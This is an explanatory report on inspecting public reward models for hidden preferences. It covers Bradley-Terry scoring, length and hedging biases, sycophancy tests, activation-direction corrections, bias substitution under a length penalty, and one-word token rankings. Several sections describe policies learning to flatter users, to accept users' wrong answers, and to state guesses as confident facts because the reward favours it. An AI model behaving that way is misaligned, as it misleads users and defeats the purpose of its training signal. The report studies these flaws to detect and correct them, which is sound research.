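# Inspecting released reward models for hidden preferences

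## Reward models and how outsiders inspect them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for the answer. AI developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models because they cannot write down a rule for what makes an answer good or have people grade every answer a model produces during training. Instead, they collect a limited set of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores during training. The language model being trained, called the policy, shifts toward answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

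A reward model may score some answers higher for reasons its developer never announced and perhaps never noticed. If it gives longer answers higher scores, a chatbot trained with it becomes long-winded. Some developers have published their reward models, so outsiders can run them on answers they choose and look for such patterns in the scores.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt with a label marking the better one. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the developer writes guidelines and crowdworkers interpret them as they choose between answers. Often the rater is a language model instead. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research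 writing, covers four open preference datasets. GPT-4 rated the 61,000 pairs in one, GPT-4o rated the 270,000 pairs in another, and people rated the other two, which hold 7,000 and 22,000 pairs. A reward model trained on either of the two larger datasets learns the preferences of a language model.

The developer then takes an existing language model, the base model, and fine-tunes it to output a score instead of text. Raters supply choices and no scores, so the fitting needs a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

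P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the network so that the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices the raters made. The loss on each pair is −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer). It is 0.31 when the network scores the chosen answer one point higher and 1.31 when it scores it one point lower, so training adjusts the network more for pairs it ranks wrongly.

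A reward model is trained on which answers raters chose, without their reasons for choosing them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 examples from a data collection used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. The lists may have been better answers, but a model given only the formatting would still learn to score lists 0.64 higher, because sigmoid(0.64) is 65.5%.

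The formula uses only the gap r(A) − r(B), so adding 100 to both scores leaves every prediction unchanged. Both answers in a training pair normally belong to the same prompt, so the training data cannot determine this added constant, which could differ for every prompt. A score of 3 on an essay about Rome and a score of 1 on a bug fix therefore don't show that the essay is better. NVIDIA accordingly compares scores only "for the same prompt" on the page for its *Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle* (2025). A score of 3 is also not a probability, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains for engineers who might read it as confidence.

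*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out, however, that the theory doesn't require both answers to share a prompt, and argues that comparisons across prompts can even improve the data. A reward model trained on such comparisons would have meaningful score gaps between prompts too. Most preference data compares answers to the same prompt, so a careful inspector compares scores only within one prompt.

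### From scores to a trained policy

Once the reward model exists, the developer has the policy answer prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Training for score alone could pull the policy a long way from sensible text, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out the mathematics. Training looks for the policy that maximises

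average score − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base model

KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how much movement the developer tolerates. This problem has an exact solution, which real training only approximates:

policy(answer) = base model(answer) × exp(β × r(answer)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to that prompt add up to 1. In a comparison of two answers, Z cancels, and so does any constant added to every score for the prompt. With β = 1, each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by e, about 2.7. The table applies both formulas, and its last column assumes that all the other answers to the prompt have equal scores.

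| Score gap | Chance that raters prefer the higher-scoring answer | Share in the trained policy of an answer that the base model gave 10% of the time (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 15% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% |
| 3 | 95% | 69% |

The value of β has a large effect on how strongly the policy favors what the reward model prefers. If the base model writes lists half the time, the 0.64-point gap for lists leads the policy to write them 65.5% of the time at β = 1, the same rate at which the raters chose them. At β = 5, with the same reward model, the policy writes lists 96% of the time.

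Because the multiplication acts on the base model's starting probability, a rare answer can stay rare even with a large reward advantage. If the base model writes a certain kind of answer once in a million times, a five-point advantage at β = 1 raises that to about once in 6,700. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, warn that a policy may never pick up some of the preferences they found, because the text in question is too different from anything the policy writes. They still think such preferences are worth finding, since it is hard to predict which ones will surface during training.

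Some developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference data and leaves no separate reward model to inspect. Outsiders can still recover a reward from the policy's probabilities in some cases. For any answer, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before training equals β × r plus a constant for the prompt, where r is the reward and β is a fixed scaling factor. Christian and Thompson's group used this relation to compute an "implicit" reward from pairs of language models. The method needs the full probabilities of both models, so outsiders can use it only on open models. The result reflects every difference between the two models, whatever its cause.

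### What an inspection measures

A reward model is unusually convenient to test because it returns one number for each text. A chatbot gives a different answer each time and reacts to small changes in wording, and somebody has to judge its answers. *Why reward models are key for alignment*, a 2024 essay in Nathan Lambert's AI training newsletter, Interconnects, argued that researchers could test a reward model for almost any viewpoint by writing two answers and seeing which scores higher. This requires access only to the model's inputs and outputs, not to the network's internals.

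The texts have to be complete, because the scores of partial sentences can't be read as value judgements. Lambert also scored a sentence as it grew word by word. "I love to" got 2.17, "I love to walk" got −0.39, and "I love to walk the dog" got 2.31.

Researchers usually ask about an attribute, a feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as bold text or praise of a named company. Comparing the average scores of many answers with and without the attribute can easily give a misleading result. Answers with lists, for example, may also be longer or more thorough, so the difference in averages mixes several effects, and for a rare attribute there may be hardly any examples to average.

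Inspectors can test for a hidden preference with a counterfactual pair, which is two answers to the same prompt that differ, as far as possible, in a single attribute. Bharadwaj and colleagues give an example for the prompt "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" One answer reads "Exercise benefits include better heart health, stronger bones, and improved mood." The other gives the same three benefits in a numbered list. Since the content is nearly identical, a difference in score should come from the formatting.

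Wang and colleagues turn this into a number, the bias strength of an attribute:

bias strength = average over prompts and pairs of [ r(answer with the attribute) − r(twin without it) ]

A bias strength of 0.5 means that the attribute adds half a point to the score on average. Whether half a point is a lot depends on the reward model. Doubling every score and halving β would give the same policy, so bias strengths from different reward models are not directly comparable. It is better to compare a bias strength with the difference between the scores that the same reward model gives to a good answer and a poor one.

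Bharadwaj and colleagues instead use a skew rate, the share of pairs in which the version with the attribute scores higher. Skew rate and bias strength can give conflicting results. If a reward model scores the version with a list 0.1 points higher in nine pairs out of ten and 2 points lower in the tenth, the skew rate is 90% but the bias strength is −0.11.

These comparisons are reliable only if the two responses in a pair differ in nothing but the attribute being tested, which is rarely the case. Even in the exercise example, "include" becomes "are" and "improved mood" becomes "mood elevation". In the same paper's example of flattery, the plain answer mentions research and the flattering one doesn't, so a lower score for the flattery might partly reflect the missing evidence. Researchers have found several ways to limit this problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues have a language model add the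 attribute, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compare the two rewrites, so that any general polish the rewriter adds is present in both. Wang and colleagues use rewriters from three different companies and look for effects that do not depend on the rewriter.

Removing a phrase also shortens the answer, so a change in score could be due to length. In its tests on reward models, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* therefore replaces the contrasting clause with a neutral one of the same length, to within a word. If the score still changes, length is not the explanation.

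### Preference, bias and hidden preference

A reward model "prefers" one kind of response to another if it consistently gives that kind a higher score. Some preferences are intended, such as preferring correct answers to wrong ones. A preference is a bias only if it conflicts with an outside standard.

The two papers compare reward models' preferences against different standards. Wang and colleagues use a strong language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a stand-in for human judgement. They count an attribute as a bias when its bias strength is above zero and the judge picks the version with the attribute less than half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per attribute and took the majority. In their results, a strong preference did not always mean strong disagreement with people. The models they tested, which included ordinary language models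 acting as judges, chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs. But the reward models among them disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, because people liked the lists too. For vague answers and for jargon, the disagreement was over 50%.

Using a language model as the judge is cheaper but riskier, because it may share the fault under investigation. In the Bharadwaj study, three commercial language models preferred flattering answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. If one of those models had been the standard, a reward model's preference for flattery would have looked like good judgement.

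In this report, a hidden preference is a consistent difference in a reward model's scores that the developer's published account omits or contradicts. If a developer announces that its reward model favours refusals of dangerous requests, higher scores for those refusals reflect an intended preference that isn't hidden. Higher scores for praise of the developer's own products would reflect a hidden preference if the developer hadn't disclosed it. The definition doesn't depend on intent, because the scores look the same whether an engineer added the preference or it came from the preference data or the base model. A hidden preference can be harmless, and a preference can be a bias even if the developer announced it.

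Some preferences are conditional, meaning they appear only on certain kinds of prompt. Wang and colleagues found that a reward model from the Chinese company Skywork favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mix of requests. An inspector who tests only the broad mix would miss this preference.

### Which reward models are public

Skywork is one of the main publishers of reward models. Its *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) series has eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, built using 40 million preference pairs. University researchers and small open-source groups have released many more, usually by fine-tuning Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma models.

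The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, published the reward model *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B RM* and the preference data alongside the rest of its Tülu 3 family of language models. Outsiders can therefore check the reward model against the comparisons that produced it. It is less clear how much this reward model shaped the finished chatbots, because Ai2's table lists direct preference optimization (DPO) as one stage of training and automatically checkable rewards as the last.

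NVIDIA goes further by releasing reward models together with the policies it trained on them. In 2024 it released Llama 3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and NVIDIA's *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences* names the chat model trained with it. The company did the same with *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The Ultra release includes the "GenRM used for RLHF", a generative reward model that reasons in text before it gives its scores. An outsider can look for a preference in the reward model and then check whether the policy has it too. NVIDIA does not do this consistently, however. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes RLHF as part of training but lists no reward model among its nine released checkpoints.

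These releases contradict a statement in a 2025 paper, in which Christian and colleagues wrote that "no major industry or nonprofit lab has openly released a reward model". Ai2 had uploaded its Tülu 3 reward model on 20 November 2024, and NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model was also out by then. Three of the ten reward models in the paper's sample came from Skywork, so the statement depends heavily on what counts as "major". It does seem to hold for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, since there is no sign that they have published the reward models that train ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For those systems, inspections of public reward models provide evidence about the technique and the kinds of preference it can introduce, but they cannot show what any particular closed reward model favours.

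One of NVIDIA's newer reward models, used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, can judge answers by written principles supplied with the prompt. NVIDIA used this to change what training rewarded from one round to the next without retraining the reward model. The weights are public, but a preference could also come from the principles, so an inspector who runs the model without them may miss it.

A reward model is now only one of several sources of training signal. NVIDIA trained its mid-sized model on 21 reinforcement learning environments with tasks in mathematics, code, safety and tool use, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). For Nemotron 3 Ultra, programs checked whether some answers followed the instructions, and language models judged others. None of those signals passes through the published reward model, which limits what even a perfect inspection of it could find.

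## Length, confidence and agreement with the user

Length was the first hidden preference that researchers measured carefully in reward models. It is also the easiest to test, because length can be measured by counting words. Developers have since tried to remove this preference, and the results can be seen in newer reward models.

### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, fitted reward models to three sets of preference data and trained a policy against each one. The answers grew longer every time. On WebGPT, a collection of questions that call for a paragraph-long answer, the average length rose from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. The researchers then sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, the reward for answers of the same length barely rose, and 98% of the gain came from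 the shift to longer answers. That share was about 73% on a set of chat dialogues and 47% on technical questions from Stack Exchange.

In one experiment, researchers dropped the learned reward model and rewarded the policy only for coming close to a target length. On WebGPT, language models acting as judges preferred this policy's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, against 58% for the normally trained policy. The judges may have favored long answers, but this can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer text and won only 48% of the time.

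The preference data was part of the cause, because the longer answer won slightly more often. When the researchers rebalanced the WebGPT data to cancel this out, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13. The reward model had mostly learned to score by length, so its accuracy on new pairs also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing gives 50%.

Skywork and Ai2 have since curated their preference data so that a reward model can't rely on length in this way. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five published reward models. Three come from Skywork's V2 series and share a training recipe, but one is built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and the others on Qwen models with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Ai2 made the fourth, also from an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The fifth is a 2023 model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot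 project. It is built on DeBERTa, an older kind of language model designed to classify text rather than write it, and was trained without any correction for length.

The length test uses GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Arithmetic is suitable because a solution can be short or long and still be right. For each problem, the researchers had a small Llama model make 100 attempts and kept one correct answer (171 words on average) and one incorrect answer (184 words). They then told the same model to rewrite the correct answer at two to three times the length, which produced an average of 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is the original or the longer rewrite.

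| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats incorrect | Verbose correct answer beats incorrect | Concise, after correction | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Ai2-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

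DeBERTa does no better than chance when the two answers are about equally long. It scores 83.7% when the correct answer is the long one, which reflects a preference for length rather than skill at arithmetic. The four newer models can tell right from wrong fairly well, but all four do worse when the correct answer is long, and Ai2's model loses 25 points. So the attempt to remove the old preference for length left a preference for brevity strong enough to rank some wrong answers above right ones.

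A reward model can reasonably prefer the shorter of two correct answers, as many users would, but length sometimes outweighs correctness, which is a fault. Padded solutions may also deserve some of their drop in score, because a small model told to lengthen a solution can introduce muddled or mistaken steps.

The newer models did not favor brevity on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that covers chat, safety and reasoning, where Fein and colleagues found that their scores still rose with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Those correlations are hard to interpret because they mix scores from different prompts, and because longer answers may really be better on some prompts. Within a single prompt from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, the correlation was much weaker, between −0.06 and 0.13 for the four newer models.

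Counterfactual pairs avoid some of this confusion. When Bharadwaj and colleagues used them to test length on everyday questions, four reward models, all trained on an earlier Skywork data collection, scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. A reward model's preference for length can reverse between chat questions and arithmetic problems, so an inspector has to say which prompts a result covers.

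### Subtracting a preference from the network

Fein's group also tried to remove the preferences they found without retraining. Their method relies on the observation that neural networks often represent a simple property, such as length, as a direction in their internal activations.

When a reward model reads a prompt and an answer, its last layer turns the text into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a vector h. A final component, the reward head, converts h into the score. In most such models the head is a weighted sum, r = w·h, where w is a fixed list of weights. The correction works on h just before it reaches the head:

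1. Run the reward model on many pairs of answers that differ in the unwanted attribute, for example the verbose and concise correct answers to the same problem, and record h for each.
2. Average the vectors for the verbose answers, average the vectors for the concise ones, and subtract the second average from the first. Scale the result to length 1 and call it p. This is the direction that separates long answers from short ones.
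3. For any new answer, compute p·h, which measures how far its vector extends in that direction.
4. Replace h with h − (p·h)p, which has no component along p, and let the head compute the score from that.

If the head is a weighted sum, the new score is r − (p·h)(w·p), where w·p is the change in reward per unit of "longness". It is positive if the reward model favors long answers and negative if it penalizes them, so the same subtraction corrects either bias.

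A toy network with two activations shows the effect, with w = (1, 1) and p = (0.6, 0.8). A concise answer has h = (2, 1) and scores 3. The verbose version adds one unit of p, which gives h = (2.6, 1.8) and a score of 4.4. After the correction, both vectors become (0.8, −0.6) and both answers score 0.2. Any other difference between the answers would remain, except for the part of it along p.

On RewardBench 2, the correction cut DeBERTa's correlation between score and length from 0.611 to 0.067, even though the researchers had found the direction using only arithmetic problems. In the arithmetic test, the correction narrowed the gap between verbose and concise results for all five models. Ai2's model recovered about 19 of the 25 points it had lost on verbose answers.

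However, the correction can only remove a bias. DeBERTa had a preference for length but no arithmetic ability, so after the correction it scored 46% to 47% on both kinds of answer, slightly worse than guessing. In another test, each reward model picked the best of 64 attempts at an arithmetic problem. The correction raised the share of correct picks from 32.8% to 36.4% for DeBERTa and changed it by 0.2 points or less for the four newer models.

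The researchers also checked whether length occupies a single direction. They trained a simple classifier to tell long answers from short ones using h, removed the direction it relied on, and trained another. They measured each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random long answer above a random short one. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1.0 means perfect separation. For Ai2's model the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so one direction held nearly all the information about length. For the smallest Skywork model it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so length must have been spread over several directions.

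Outsiders can apply this correction only to reward models with public weights. It also requires examples of the attribute, so it can measure and remove only preferences that somebody already suspects.

### Hedging and the order of options

A chatbot should say when it isn't sure of an answer, and whether training encourages this depends on how the reward model scores honest expressions of doubt. Fein and colleagues took questions from four benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, and gave each reward model two versions of the same answer. One began with "The answer is" and the other with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

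The researchers wanted the scores to fall in this order, from highest to lowest: a correct answer stated directly, a correct answer with the hedge, a wrong answer with the hedge, and a wrong answer stated directly. This order allows a reward model to lower the score of a correct answer for hedging, as long as every correct answer scores above every wrong one and a wrong answer scores higher with the hedge than without it.

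None of the five met this standard. When the correct answer contained the hedge, the reward models scored it above a wrong answer less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for DeBERTa and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the newer models. On multiple-choice arithmetic, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a plainly stated wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher in 0.7% of cases. Training a policy on such scores would reward it for stating guesses as facts.

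The subtraction worked well here, reducing the average penalty on hedging to between −3.6 and 1.8 points across the five models while accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed about the same. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B had preferred the direct version of a correct answer 99.7% of the time on questions where it could rank the options correctly and 98.6% of the time where it couldn't. After the correction, these figures fell to 65.4% and 33.7%. The network already contained information about which questions were hard for it, but the penalty on hedging had masked it.

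Removing the hedging direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B worked, but it also shrank the model's average score gap between good and bad answers on RewardBench 2 from 10.7 to 7.6. Although the model ranked answers as accurately as before, a policy trained on the corrected scores at the same β would stay closer to its base model.

In a second experiment, the researchers used labels instead of phrases. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and checked whether each reward model preferred higher confidence on the questions it could answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation between preferred confidence and actual correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 after the correction. The two Llama-based models had started out better, and the full correction made them worse because some of their preference for confident labels had been justified. For Skywork's Llama-based model, the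 correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13. Subtracting only half of the component along each direction avoided the loss, so the strength of the correction has to be chosen separately for each reward model.

Reward models are also sensitive to the order of a question's options. Fein's group moved the correct option from A to B to C to D without changing the rest of the question, and found that accuracy changed with position in all five models. On multiple-choice arithmetic, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was 27.7 points for DeBERTa and between 7.6 and 17.2 points for the others. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models tended to favour the first. Subtracting the position directions cut DeBERTa's standard deviation to 4.3 points but made little difference to most of the others. The group also found weak sensitivity to the writing styles of particular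 language models, which a later section covers.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Early evidence on sycophancy in reward models came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study led by Anthropic staff. The researchers had access to the reward model used to train Claude 2, which Anthropic has never released, and used it to pick the best of many candidate answers. As they picked from larger sets, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They then modified the reward model by adding text to its input in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. The modified version chose more truthful answers, so the same network could identify more truthful answers than those it normally rewarded.

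To find the cause, Sharma's group had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's public preference data on 23 features, such as whether an answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula similar to Bradley–Terry, in which each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of being preferred. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being preferred.

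Three years later, Fein and colleagues ran a stricter test on the public models. They added a sentence to each question in which the user says what they think the answer is, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. Agreement is regressive if the reward model then gives its highest score to the user's wrong answer, and progressive if it gives its highest score to the user's right answer.

The experiment included only questions on which the reward model scored the correct option highest when the user offered no opinion. If a reward model gets a question wrong by itself, shifting its scores toward the user's suggestion might be sensible, since the user may know better. That reason doesn't apply when the model gets the question right by itself and the user's suggestion is wrong. Without the filter, the experiment would mix up deference with ignorance, and weak reward models would look more sycophantic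 than they are.

| Reward model | Agrees with a user who is wrong (ideal: 0%) | Agrees with a user who is right (ideal: 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Ai2-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Even the best model switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one on almost a quarter of the questions. DeBERTa accepted the user's answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong, as if only the suggestion mattered. Ai2's model almost never rejected a user's correct answer, but it accepted a wrong one more than half the time. The three Skywork models had the same training recipe, but their rates ranged from 23.7% to 43.1%, so the base model makes a difference.

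The researchers repeated the subtraction with a direction for agreement. To find this direction in step 1, they used pairs in which the user suggests an answer and the assistant either repeats it or gives a different one. Subtracting it made most of the models less likely to give in when the user was wrong, but also less likely to benefit when the user was right. On BIG-bench, a collection of reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate of giving in fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. Its rate of accepting help, meaning the share of questions that it got wrong alone but right with the user's help, fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. On multiple-choice arithmetic, Ai2's model got worse in both respects, as its rate of giving in rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and its rate of accepting help fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. Across the five models and four benchmarks, the rate of accepting help fell in 18 of the 20 cases.

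A correction for length or hedging can rely on the answer's text alone. Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, so correcting for it also depends on whether the user is right, which the reward model itself has to judge. Subtracting one direction treats every agreeing answer alike, so it can't lower the scores of only the answers that agree with a mistaken user.

The classifier test supports this explanation. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the last layer of these networks. A classifier trained to tell agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.77, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for telling long answers from short ones. Good and bad agreement therefore look much the same in the last layer. A correction that acts earlier in the network or in a more complicated way might still work, because the test didn't cover those cases.

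Retraining did not help with sycophancy either. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither answer had a given fault, had GPT-4o add the fault to the losing answer, and trained the reward models further on the edited pairs. This taught the models to prefer answers without the fault. Their disagreement with human majorities fell by 22.8 percentage points for vague answers and 17.1 for jargon. For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, although a change that small could be chance with only 100 test questions. The researchers attribute the rise to overcorrection, because even before retraining their reward models had favoured agreeable answers slightly less often than people did.

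The Bharadwaj result is compatible with Fein's because the two groups measured different things, and a reward model could pass one test and fail the other. In the Bharadwaj study, the sycophantic answer validates the user's opinion and echoes their language. Fein's group measured whether a reward model accepts a factual error.

The preference data seems to be less one-sided than the early work suggested. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) evaluated three public datasets, including the one Sharma's group had used, with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Winning answers were somewhat more validating on average, but there were many ties, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. If raters mostly reward agreement when it is deserved, a reward model trained on their choices will learn that agreement is usually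 a good sign. That would help explain why useful and harmful agreement are so hard to separate.

### What a length penalty did to a policy

Most of these corrections were tested on reward models alone. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested one by training a policy with it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model against Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model used in the tests above, and subtracted a length penalty from every score. The penalty was 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, and they repeated the training four times at each setting.

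| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the policy stated | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But on open trivia questions, the policy became much less accurate while stating slightly more confidence in its answers. A developer who checked only answer length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed both problems. Training without the penalty caused neither, so the penalty must be responsible.

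Lamparth's group calls this bias substitution, in which the pressure to score highly moves from the penalised attribute to another that the reward model also favours. Confidence is plausibly one such attribute, because hedging takes words and this reward model already gives hedged answers lower scores, so a length penalty gives the policy a second reason to drop them. The researchers did not test this step directly, however. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, but 15 of those came from the policy being wrong more often and only 4 from higher confidence. The experiment covers one reward model, one policy and one set of training prompts, and the accuracy figure of 41% has a wide 95% interval of 29% to 52%.

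Rewarding brevity could in principle also reward agreement with the user. The researchers examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. But sycophancy did not change significantly in the training run. Before training, the policy already gave up correct answers under pushback about 65% of the time, which left limited room for an increase.

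Lamparth and colleagues also prove a limit on any test that scores a fixed collection of answers before and after a correction, as nearly all the tests in this section do. No such test can show whether the correction removed a bias, moved it to another attribute or did harm, even if the test's designers know the true quality of every answer. This is because a trained policy depends on its base model as well as on the reward. The proof constructs four base models and pairs each with the same corrected reward model. The fixed test gives identical results in all four cases, but one policy improves without gaining a new bias, another improves but gains one, a third only swaps one bias for another, and the fourth gets worse.

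An older length correction fits a curve of score against length over many prompts and subtracts it from the scores. Across five real reward models, this reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 with all prompts pooled. But within single prompts, where a policy's answers compete, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases and found none that reported enough to show that the bias had gone rather than moved to another attribute. They propose applying the reward model to a policy, either by training briefly or by picking the best of many answers, and measuring several attributes before and after, including ones that nobody tried to correct.

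## Scoring every one-word answer in ten reward models

The tests for length, hedging and sycophancy all began with a researcher who suspected a particular preference and wrote answers to check for it. Christian and colleagues wanted a search that didn't depend on such a suspicion. Their 2025 paper borrows an idea from the programmer Bruce Dawson, who pointed out that a common computer number format has only about four billion values, so engineers can test a mathematical function on all of them. Similarly, researchers can list every one-word answer a chatbot might give, though they can't list every longer answer.

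Each language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2. The researchers scored every token as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and sorted the tokens by score. For a Llama-based model, there would be about 16 billion possible two-token answers.

Reward models score partial sentences erratically. The wording of the question avoids this problem because one word is a complete answer to it. This works only for tokens that are whole words, and the vocabularies also contain word fragments, pieces of computer code, emoji and runs of spaces.

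The ten reward models came from the January 2025 leaderboard of RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether reward models give the better of two answers a higher score. Nine were in the top twenty, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. Four are built on Gemma 2 and six on a version of Llama 3.

### Two reward models from one developer

A developer listed as Ray2333 made three of the ten. The table shows some of the highest and lowest tokens for two of them.

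| | Built on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | Built on Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | LOVE (4.56), felicity (4.47), sonder (4.22), HOPE (4.16), wonder (4.09) | freedom (3.36), LOVE (3.25), LIFE (3.20), CONNECTION (2.97), imagination (2.84) |
| Among the lowest | Hitler (−9.56), murderers (−9.50), ransomware (−9.38), blacks (−9.25) | .assertFalse (−11.43), homosexuals (−11.31), jihadists (−11.06), .startswith (−11.00) |

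The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. It is an odd word for a reward model to score highly, and it is not among the Llama-based model's highest-scoring tokens.

The bottoms of the two lists differ even more. The Gemma-based model gives its lowest scores to slurs and words about violence, and the Llama-based model mostly to fragments of code. The 2025 paper suggests that the first pattern reflects training for harmlessness and the second training for helpfulness. But according to the 2026 follow-up by Christian and colleagues, the developer trained both models on the same preference data, so different objectives in the data can't explain the contrast. The remaining possible explanations are the base model, the size of the network or chance.

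The researchers compared how the ten models ranked the tokens, because the raw scores are on different scales. One model's average score across the tokens was −30.4 and another's was 16.6. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of token pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. Every pair of reward models had a positive τ, but some pairs agreed much more than others.

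The researchers then tested what predicts agreement between two reward models. Sharing a base model, sharing a developer, having a similar size and having a similar leaderboard position each predicted agreement on its own. With all four in one regression, leaderboard position accounted for nearly all of the effect, and the base model's contribution was borderline (p < 0.10). These factors overlap heavily. The three 27-billion-parameter Gemma models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th on the leaderboard, and the three best Llama models ranked 10th, 11th and 12th. Ten models are too few to separate the causes, and the 2026 paper studied the question with controlled experiments.

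### Words for groups of people

Both Ray2333 models gave very low scores to words for minority groups, and the other lists contain more examples. Christian and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training reward models to give harmful answers low scores. The harmful answers in preference data often insult particular groups, and if words for those groups seldom appear in neutral or favourable answers, the reward model learns to give the words themselves low scores. Hate-speech detectors have made the same error with words such as "Muslim" and "mosque".

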